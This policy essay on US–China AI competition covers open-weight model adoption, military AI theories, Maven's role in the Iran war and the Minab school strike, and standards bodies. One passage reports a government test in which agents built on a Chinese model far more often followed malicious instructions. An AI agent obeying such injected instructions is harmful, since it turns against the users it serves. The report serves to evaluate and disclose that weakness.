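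The Chinese side would like users to find it harder to leave. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they note that the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence." Graylin sees commercial competition rather than a national plan. In Graylin's account, Alibaba published Qwen to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to recruit talented researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. Graylin accepts that the Chinese government can direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

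China could change the terms on which its models are available. Moonshot's licence already imposes extra requirements on large customers, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. But users would lose access only to future versions, and could switch to Gemma or another open model. As long as developers can switch easily, neither China nor the United States has much leverage over them.

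Lock-in is stronger for chips than for models, and for now Chinese models reinforce Nvidia's advantage because most of them run on its hardware. But developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to adapt their models to Chinese chips, and Graylin expects China eventually to sell chips and models abroad together. If the most popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips, their users would have a reason to buy those chips. I think this threatens the American position more than the model sales American companies are losing today, though it cannot become serious until Huawei has chips to export.

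### The American replies

Supporters of American exports can accept all this and still argue that the United States holds the layers that matter most. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. This is plausible for the largest data centres, whose owners need a steady supply of new chips, but less so for a company that runs a small open model on a few machines it already owns. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) instead named clouds and models as the most important layers for an export campaign.

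Revenue is the stronger reply if exports are meant to pay for research. American developers can lose most of the world's downloads and still earn enough from demanding customers to build the next frontier model. Muhaj and Kennedy agree that the frontier is profitable but describe it as an expensive market with few buyers. Most customers abroad need an affordable model that works in their language and runs on modest equipment. If American companies leave those customers to others, they keep the revenue but give up the wide adoption that officials say they want.

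Muhaj and Kennedy therefore recommend that the United States also offer secure, mid-priced open-weight models. There is some evidence that this would work. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with what is typical for its size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the typical number, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than is typical. Chinese models still have many more downloads in total, but users clearly do not avoid American open models when good ones exist.

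It is unclear who would pay for American open models. A developer that gives away a strong model may lose customers for its closed one. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that it is uncertain whether even Chinese companies can turn wide adoption into a lasting business. Chipmakers have a clearer motive, because every open model that runs well on their chips helps them sell more. Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 models or versions of models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. AMD's large ones were mostly conversions of other developers' work. Nvidia gains whether its customers run its own Nemotron models or Alibaba's Qwen, so its interests only partly match those of a government that wants both the chips and the models to be American.

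### Has popularity brought influence?

China's lead in open models would matter more to Washington if it gave Beijing power over the people and governments that use them. The first of two fears is that the models will change what users believe. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that small design choices could make a model favour China and disparage the United States without repeating official propaganda, and that this could shape opinion if such models came to dominate fields like education. It gives no example of a country where using Chinese models has changed public opinion.

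ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues in its title that users abroad have put up with Chinese censorship. This shows that they care more about price and quality, but not that the censorship has persuaded them of anything. Users can also remove some of it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Few schools or small businesses would go to that trouble, and a bias that nobody has noticed is harder to remove than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. Both are unlikely to appear in routine work such as Airbnb's summaries of customer complaints.

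The other fear is that a supplier could threaten to cut off a government that depends on it. Open weights are badly suited to such a threat because copies already downloaded keep working. I know of no government that has changed a policy because its companies use Qwen or DeepSeek.

The United States has a better record, but it comes from chips and investment. G42 gave up its Chinese hardware to get Microsoft's money, and Qatar accepted American operators and security checks in return for chips. In both cases Washington won its concessions before it granted access, from buyers with few alternatives. This is evidence that bargaining over scarce technology works, but neither American nor Chinese experience has so far shown that a country gains influence once its models are popular.

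## Does military adoption of AI favour the United States?

The Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", as CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* notes. Armed forces can adopt AI they develop at home or download for free, so American export policy does not determine who gains. The United States has the world's largest military budget and leads in chips and frontier models, but scholars disagree about whether these will give it a lasting military advantage.

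### Horowitz's theory: money and reorganisation

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, proposes adoption-capacity theory. He argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much the equipment costs to buy or build, and on how far an armed force must change its recruiting, training and operations to use it well. Rivals quickly copy an innovation that is cheap and requires little reorganisation, and the leader loses its advantage. Only rich states can copy an expensive one. When an innovation requires deep reorganisation, old and successful organisations often fail to adopt it even if they can afford it.

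Chavez's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* describes the main cases:

| Innovation | Money | Reorganisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies built submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter them |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling | Low | Major powers built them, and many allies relied on American protection |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

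The dreadnought, a battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, is the best warning for a leading military power. It made older battleships obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, which was much larger than Germany's. Germany had fewer old ships to replace, and after a period of being behind, it gained on Britain.

In a 2018 essay, Horowitz suggested that military AI might spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI. That would narrow the gaps between the United States and China and between other countries. But Horowitz thought the leading countries might keep their advantage if the most important uses came from purely military research, or if compute cost too much for most countries.

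### Ding and Dafoe's theory: a strong civilian industry

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) reply that an army can acquire a technology without being able to gain much from it. Their reasoning about armed forces is similar to Ding's theory of economic power, and their test case is electricity.

Electricity changed war through searchlights, radio, central control of a ship's guns, and factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end of the war its electrified factories were making 30,000 a year. Experts in the late nineteenth century had instead expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a destructive ray.

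These changes took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar became important only in the Second World War, half a century after the discovery behind it.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology helps armed forces most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry, because most of the engineers and investment are there. Russia's military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the First World War cut off the foreign parts it needed. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skills to protect its messages. The Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

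Russia was poorer than Britain overall, which could explain the same result. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, and found Russia much closer to Britain. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines. Electricity is also only one case.

### What the theories predict

| | Horowitz | Ding and Dafoe |
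|---|---|---|
| United States | Leads in expensive, complex systems if its forces can reorganise, but not in cheap ones | Gains a large advantage from its AI industry, mostly after decades |
| China | Can afford any system, so reorganisation is the main difficulty | Also gains, because it has a large industry and many engineers |
| Smaller states | Adopt cheap systems and find ways to counter expensive ones | Can buy single systems but fall behind across the whole force |

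Both theories could be partly right, since cheap drones might spread everywhere while the countries with the best AI industries pull ahead in logistics, intelligence and production. The main disagreement is over whether commercial AI, which anyone can buy, will narrow the gap between armed forces.

The evidence so far is a better test of Horowitz's argument than of Ding and Dafoe's. If AI's largest military effects take as long to arrive as electricity's did, they will not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster, and AI that does engineering work could bring these effects even sooner.

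### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an "AI-first" strategy. He judged that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI, and wanted the armed forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release.

The Pentagon soon reported a 1,775 percent increase in AI use, but adoption was still below 50 percent (Rogelberg, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, 2026). An increase of that size, nearly nineteenfold, is easy to achieve from a low starting point, and it measures how often people use AI rather than whether it helps them. Congress's auditors also warned that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had little guarantee that the services' own research would match his priorities (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog*, 2026).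 This fits Horowitz's theory well, since the Pentagon has plenty of money but struggles to get large, old organisations to change together.

The Pentagon's suppliers fit Ding and Dafoe's theory. During the Iran war, the Pentagon used software from Palantir and Anduril and models from Anthropic without having to invent any of them. The drawback is that a company can object to how the military uses its product, as Anthropic did in a public dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026. But the military had other suppliers. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration defended Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit by telling the court that Musk's AI had helped enable strikes on Iran.

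### China's use of commercial and open models

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also rely on civilian AI, some of it American. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at PLA-linked institutions had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to answer military questions. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET studied nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found that state-owned defence companies still won the most contracts, but the majority of suppliers with several contracts came from outside the traditional defence industry.

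These findings support Horowitz's expectation that commercial AI will spread easily between rival armed forces. Washington cannot take back Llama and does not control DeepSeek's weights. The findings also support Ding and Dafoe, because China has the kind of civilian industry that Russia lacked in 1914. The shortage of advanced chips may hurt the PLA less than it hurts Chinese companies, since the government can reserve chips for military use.

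It is much harder to tell how well the PLA uses AI. A procurement notice shows what an army wants to buy, and a research paper may never lead to a working system. In an earlier CSET study of Chinese military journals, Sam Bresnick found that PLA experts worried about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has not tested in combat whether its commanders can work with these systems.

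### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best evidence that a smaller state can adopt military technology quickly. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, at a few hundred dollars each. Most had no AI guidance. But a 2025 study for CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that AI that keeps a drone on course for its target after the pilot loses contact could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a force needs about a quarter as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

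AI has helped much less with choosing targets. Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times that they leave the final decision to a human, and one of them said automatic targeting would find fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the American military's main AI targeting program. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. The field moves fast, so Maven may have improved a great deal since then.

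Ukraine's use of drones closely fits Horowitz's theory, because the drones are cheap and a country fighting for survival has a strong reason to reorganise its military. Russia has adopted them too, so neither side has kept an advantage for long. Both armies depend on motors, batteries and electronics from China, the largest maker of small civilian drones, which Ding and Dafoe's theory helps explain. If cheap drones decide future wars, China's civilian industry will give it a stronger base than the United States has.

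### Maven in the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest test so far of AI in an American campaign. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program that staff use to plan strikes. It can suggest and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for it, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

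American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, credited AI with reducing some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said that warnings of Iranian threats now reached pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, gives these as examples of AI's advantages. The faster warnings are the more convincing example, because a pilot who learns of a missile sooner is safer. The benefit to a country of striking more targets per day is less clear.

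Cooper said the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. By July, he had reportedly told Washington that American forces had mostly run out of targets on their list. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

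The war with Iran shows that a country can be far ahead in adopting military AI and still not get what it wants. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan and did not achieve its aims. Maven helps staff carry out a strategy that political leaders choose, and the campaign against Iran might have achieved less without it. Iran did not have to build its own Maven, because it could use missiles and geography against American forces, much as weaker navies used submarines against carriers.

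American partners are gaining access to similar tools. The American command in the Middle East has announced a joint AI task force with the UAE, and reportedly used a system like Maven to help Saudi Arabia against the Houthis in Yemen. This spreads military AI on American terms, but it also makes the United States partly responsible for how its partners use the technology.

### The school in Minab

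On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156 dead, including 120 students. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of its compound.

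The evidence that the United States carried out the attack on the school is strong. Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence, but the next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation also found the United States responsible. By June the American government had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

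People still disagree about whether the attack was a crime. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had deliberately aimed at the school building and found reasonable grounds to believe it had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*). A preliminary American assessment suggested that the military had not meant to hit a school and may have used outdated intelligence, according to CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a crew can deliberately aim at a building that its commanders have misidentified.

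The role of AI is also in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the human analysts who had built the target list over many years and missed the school's new walls, its separate entrance and public information about it. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst did note the school, but the note did not reach the people who needed it because the military's databases did not share information.

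In September, however, Bloomberg's sources said an unreleased Pentagon review had found several causes of the strike, including old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on Maven. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than these findings. Outlook India reported that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

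The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its review. Investigators gave their findings to the American command in April. An official told CNN, in an article carried by Egypt Independent, that the delay since then was needed to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers would hold them until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, and until it does, nobody outside can judge how much Maven contributed.

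American forces made deadly targeting mistakes before they had Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. AI might have prevented the attack in Minab, since software can compare old and new satellite images or look up an address online. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them."

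The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's watchdog found the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures to reduce civilian harm. Horowitz's theory is about this kind of organisational weakness. The United States could buy software that speeds up targeting much more easily than it could connect its databases and keep enough people to question the results.

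Faster targeting also leads to more mistakes at a given error rate. If one target in a thousand is a mistake, a force that strikes 13,000 targets makes 13 mistakes. If AI lets a force strike five times as many targets as it otherwise could in the same period, its error rate must fall by four fifths to keep the number of mistakes the same.

### If rivals will adopt anyway, is testing worth the delay?

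Officials who expect China to adopt military AI whatever the United States does may see each month of testing as an advantage to China. Historians of technology have long criticised this kind of determinism, but Walton (2019) finds in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and political leaders often treat technology as transformative in itself.

A calculation shows how the belief weakens the case for testing. Suppose a system that works would save 10 lives a month, while one with a hidden flaw would save nobody and cause 200 deaths before anyone noticed. Three months of testing would find the flaw three times out of four. If the probability of a flaw is *p*, testing saves 150*p* lives on average, and the delay loses 30(1 − *p*). Testing therefore saves more lives than it loses if *p* is greater than one in six.

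If officials think a rival is about to deploy a similar system, they may estimate that each month of delay will lead to 20 deaths instead of 10. They should then test only if they think a flaw is more than about 29 percent likely. But a capable rival could also exploit the flaw. If that doubled the deaths from a flaw to 400, the threshold would return to one in six. A rival's progress is therefore a reason to hurry only if it increases the harm from delay proportionally more than the harm from failure.

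Supporters of rapid adoption reply that delay also has victims, though they are harder to name. Pilots may die because a warning system was still in trials, and a rival that thinks American forces have fallen behind may be more willing to start a war. If AI identifies civilians better than tired analysts, slow adoption also leads to more civilian deaths. Developments Today reports that Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg required every military branch to adopt Maven by September 2026, and that officials defended the decision by saying targeting in Iran had improved overall, even with Minab included.

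The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Lewis warns that a military that doesn't assess its strikes afterwards cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

The argument for speed is much stronger for some uses than for others. A warning to a pilot is worth little if it comes late, and a false alarm usually does limited harm. Speed matters less for fixed targets, because the American military compiles lists of them over years, long before a war. A fresh check of the Minab compound in the months before the war would have taken some analysts' time, but it would not have slowed the campaign.

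## How standards shape who benefits from AI's spread

Supporters of AI exports and of export controls mostly argue about which country's companies should sell AI, and to whom. Other analysts focus more on the rules that come with a technology, such as how products must connect, which tests they must pass and whose laboratories may run them. A country whose companies own the necessary patents and already meet the rules can gain more than another country that uses AI just as widely. In this argument, analysts take the spread of AI for granted and consider only who profits from it.

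### Three kinds of standard

Customers create a de facto standard by choosing the same product. Nvidia's CUDA software is one, and David Sacks wanted American AI as a whole to become another.

A formal standard is a document that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but companies that ignore legal requirements, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, risk fines or losing access to the EU market.

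Formal standards often supply the detail that a law leaves out. The EU's AI Act places broad duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. European standards bodies write the detailed standards, and regulators presume that a company following the approved ones complies with the law. The people who draft the standards therefore have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have the standards first. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and systems built into other products have until August 2028 (EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*).

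### How a committee writes a standard

ISO develops AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in a committee called SC 42. The committee's members are national standards bodies with one vote each. A member proposes a project, which goes ahead only if enough others agree to work on it. Experts, many of them company employees, write a draft and revise it as members comment. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

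A company that sends engineers to every meeting, with a design it has already tested, can have more influence than a government that only votes at the end. Governments are the full members of the ITU, though companies can join its technical work. In 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards, companies vote for themselves. According to China Policy's *global 5G standards*, a proposal there needs more than 71 percent of the votes, so a group with 30 percent can block it.

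### How a standard becomes an advantage

The most direct gain comes from patents. If a standard requires a company's patented invention, every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a licence from that company. Patent owners normally promise to license on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but that phrase is vague enough to leave much to dispute in court. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026) puts the market for 5G patent licences at about $15 billion a year, so each percentage point of that market is worth about $150 million a year. Patents may matter less in AI, where many standards describe how to manage risk rather than how to build a device.

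Complying with a standard also costs less for whoever shaped it. A company whose product served as the model has little to change, while its rivals may have to redesign theirs.

Governments and large companies can turn a voluntary standard into a condition of sale by writing it into their contracts. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects American work on AI agents to influence procurement in this way. China published a voluntary standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk in October 2025. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, warns in its *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) that Chinese customers may soon expect European suppliers to pass the assessment.

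Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's test results. Suppose an evaluation costs $200,000 and a company sells in 30 countries. The company pays $200,000 if all 30 accept one laboratory's report, but $6 million if each requires its own test. A group of countries that recognised only each other's laboratories would give its own companies that cost advantage over outsiders.

### Huawei and 5G

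The Chinese government first promoted its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, in markets where it had influence, hoping the rest of the world would follow. Morris (2019) reports in *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse* that this failed, as did a similar attempt with 4G. Chinese companies then set out to become the most influential participants in the international standard. By one consultant's count, their share of telecoms patents filed in Europe rose from 4 percent in 2008 to 40 percent in 2017.

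The best-known dispute over 5G was about channel coding, which adds extra bits to a signal so that the receiver can correct errors. Huawei favoured polar codes, invented by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan. Qualcomm and other Western companies favoured an older method called LDPC. ABI Research noted that the basic LDPC patents had expired while those on polar codes were still in force. The choice therefore affected royalties as well as performance. Not every Chinese company sided with Huawei. A Lenovo vice president quoted by China Policy said that Lenovo and many other Chinese companies had supported LDPC at two meetings in 2016.

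3GPP eventually chose LDPC for the channel that carries users' data and polar codes for the channel that carries the instructions managing the connection. Morris called this a massive win for Huawei. It has brought in less money than that suggests, judging by the licensing figures for 2024 that IEEE ComSoc collected, which are not limited to 5G:

| Company | Patent licensing revenue | Share of the company's total revenue |
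|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | $5.6 billion | 14% |
| Nokia | $2.3 billion | 10% |
| Ericsson | $1.6 billion | 6% |
| Huawei | $0.6 billion | 0.5% |

Huawei has the most 5G patents, but Qualcomm ranks above it when analysts weight patents by how often other patents cite them and how many countries they cover. Huawei says it has paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it has received. However, its patents are worth more than its licensing revenue because it also makes phones and can trade licences with other patent owners instead of paying them in full.

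Huawei has done much better at selling equipment. In 2025 it was the largest supplier of mobile radio equipment worldwide, as well as in Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and Africa. It ranked third in Europe and outside the top three in North America (TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026)). Analysts quoted by Signal Integrity Journal (2026) put its share of telecoms equipment revenue outside North America at a record 41 percent.

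Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all follow the 5G standard, so the standard cannot explain why customers choose Huawei over the other two. Price, state support and the range of Huawei's products are more likely reasons. Huawei's position in 3GPP, the body that develops the standard, also did not protect it when the American government shut it out of American networks and cut off its supply of advanced chips.

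Market share can also be a misleading measure of who benefits from a standard. The United States has no large maker of mobile radio equipment, yet an American company, Qualcomm, earns the most from patents on mobile standards.

3GPP has power over 5G because phones and radio masts from different makers are useless unless they can communicate. A chatbot, by contrast, can work well without following any international standard. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, are more like phones, because an agent that books a trip has to deal with other companies' systems.

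### American work on standards

The main American standards effort focuses on AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, began it in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work. NIST helps companies develop voluntary standards and tries to keep American leadership in international bodies. It supports open protocols that let agents from different developers communicate. It also studies how an agent can prove its identity and what its user has authorised it to do.

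One stated aim of this work is "cementing U.S. dominance", consistent with the White House order that made worldwide adoption of American AI standards official policy. That aim could make it harder to win support abroad, because foreign standards bodies have little reason to vote for another country's dominance. A useful open protocol might spread anyway.

NIST also tests models. In July 2026 it introduced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade them in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers find it harder to prepare a model for a test when they have not seen the data.

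CAISI is in poor shape. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Since September's change of terminology, it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

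### China's proposals and the new organisation in Shanghai

China has put forward a series of international plans, beginning with its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for common standards for computing power and for AI's energy and water use, according to ANSI (2025), the American standards institute. A Chinese government guide translated by CSET set targets for 2026 of more than 50 new national and industry standards and participation in at least 20 international ones. These targets measure activity rather than influence, since a country can take part in developing a standard without shaping it.

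On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include coordinating members' governance rules and technical standards, training officials and engineers, and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it.

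WAICO's council will try to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. If all 29 signatories join but only the minimum of 20 attend and vote, 14 can pass a decision. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation may start very small.

Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly brings together work China already does with individual countries. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through cheap models and infrastructure than through official documents.

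China's technical work may matter more than its declarations. At a forum in Shanghai the day after the signing, China's main electronics standards institute and its partners released AI benchmarks for international use, along with standards for connecting agents. They want other countries to recognise the test results, which would give Chinese companies the kind of saving described above. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) notes that the agent standards are designed to work with existing global protocols. Companies do not always side with their own governments. Microsoft's Chinese arm and the German testing company TÜV SÜD, for example, helped launch a related partnership.

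### Would Chinese rules hurt American companies?

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argued that cheap Chinese models may bring Chinese standards with them as they spread, while Chinese diplomats promote similar rules in international bodies. They argued that if other governments adopt those rules, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, and American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas.

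Wong and Fedasiuk's clearest example is a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. If a third country used such a benchmark to choose AI for its schools, an American developer might have to train its model to repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan or give up the contract. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in international talks on AI instead of treating them as a threat to U.S. sovereignty.

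Their argument depends on other governments adopting Chinese rules, and few seem eager to. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese training without endorsing China's vision of AI governance. Since then, 29 countries have signed the WAICO agreement, which is a stronger commitment than attending training. But membership is open to every state without conditions, and joining does not oblige a country to censor its chatbots.

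Governments may also copy Chinese rules for their own reasons. Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz found that many emerging economies imitate China's approach to data because they want more control over data and stronger domestic industries (cited in Masoud 2026, *Diffuse and Democratize*). A law requiring companies to store data locally would burden Chinese cloud companies as well as American ones.

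Many of these countries don't want either power to write their rules. According to Basu, they are willing to consider China's emphasis on state control and public order but also see value in human rights safeguards, and they want development help from anyone who offers it. The United Nations gives them a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said that month that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was speaking at the conference celebrating WAICO, which he welcomed.

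Magliveras points out that the UN process cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. Countries that want to stay independent therefore have more power as buyers than as UN delegates, because they can refuse to buy AI that would be hard to replace, whichever country it comes from.

### Does trust sell AI?

Brad Smith of Microsoft treats trust as a condition for selling AI abroad, and Masoud wants Washington to offer its partners audited AI and common standards. If they are right, strict safety and security standards would help American exporters.

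This is plausible for some customers. At the list prices given earlier, a customer that generates a billion tokens a year would pay $4,400 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $50,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If reliable tests found that the American model reduced the chance of a serious failure that year by one percentage point, the extra $45,600 would be worth paying for a customer that would lose more than about $4.6 million in such a failure. A bank could easily lose that much, unlike a small shop.

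There is no good direct evidence, such as a comparison of sales before and after an AI product earned a certificate. The indirect evidence is mixed. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Yet developers still build most new adapted open models from Chinese ones. Those developers had already decided to use an open model, so their choices are not evidence about banks that avoided open models.

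Masoud also cites a RAND estimate that China's share of the global market for language models rose from about 3 to 13 percent after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The gains were largest in developing countries and countries closer to China, and smaller among American allies. Trust could explain this pattern, but so could income, since customers in poorer countries have more reason to choose a cheap model.

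Customers need to trust the supplier as well as the product. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June damaged trust in the supplier, and a safety certificate would not repair it, because the models were no less safe than before. Blablová told CEIAS that such sudden changes might make China look like the more predictable partner.

American companies would also need tests that foreigners trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on evaluators they choose. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it had not been published. The Information reported in early November that the administration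 was still refusing to release information about it. An Indonesian ministry has little reason to trust tests it cannot read about, from a centre whose staff report to the White House.

Even a credible standard would favour American companies only where they met it and their Chinese rivals did not. SESEC points out that China's new risk standard draws on the same ISO/IEC guidance that European standards bodies use. Chinese companies that prepare for China's standard have therefore done part of the work of preparing for European ones.

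### Late standards, large companies and low prices

Standards committees struggle to keep up with AI. An ISO standard normally takes three years to write, while leading developers release new models several times a year. China has the same difficulty. In April 2026 Chinese experts reviewed ten draft standards for AI chips and computing, most of which were only guidance documents because the technology was still changing. One draft described a common way to program chips from different makers, which could have weakened the hold CUDA gives Nvidia. SESEC reported that comments on this draft were overwhelmingly negative because it demanded more than many major chipmakers could do. Standards for managing risk go out of date more slowly than standards for particular technologies, but they give a country's companies less of a technical advantage.

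Standards can also protect large companies from small ones. If documentation and testing cost $2 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of sales for a company that sells $10 billion and 20 percent for one that sells $10 million. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to the committees that write the standards. In mobile radio equipment, where all suppliers follow shared standards, five companies had 96 percent of the market in the first half of 2026, though the cost of research also keeps newcomers out (Fierce Network, *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group*, 2026). American officials might welcome this effect abroad, because many of the largest AI companies are American, but American start-ups would welcome it less.

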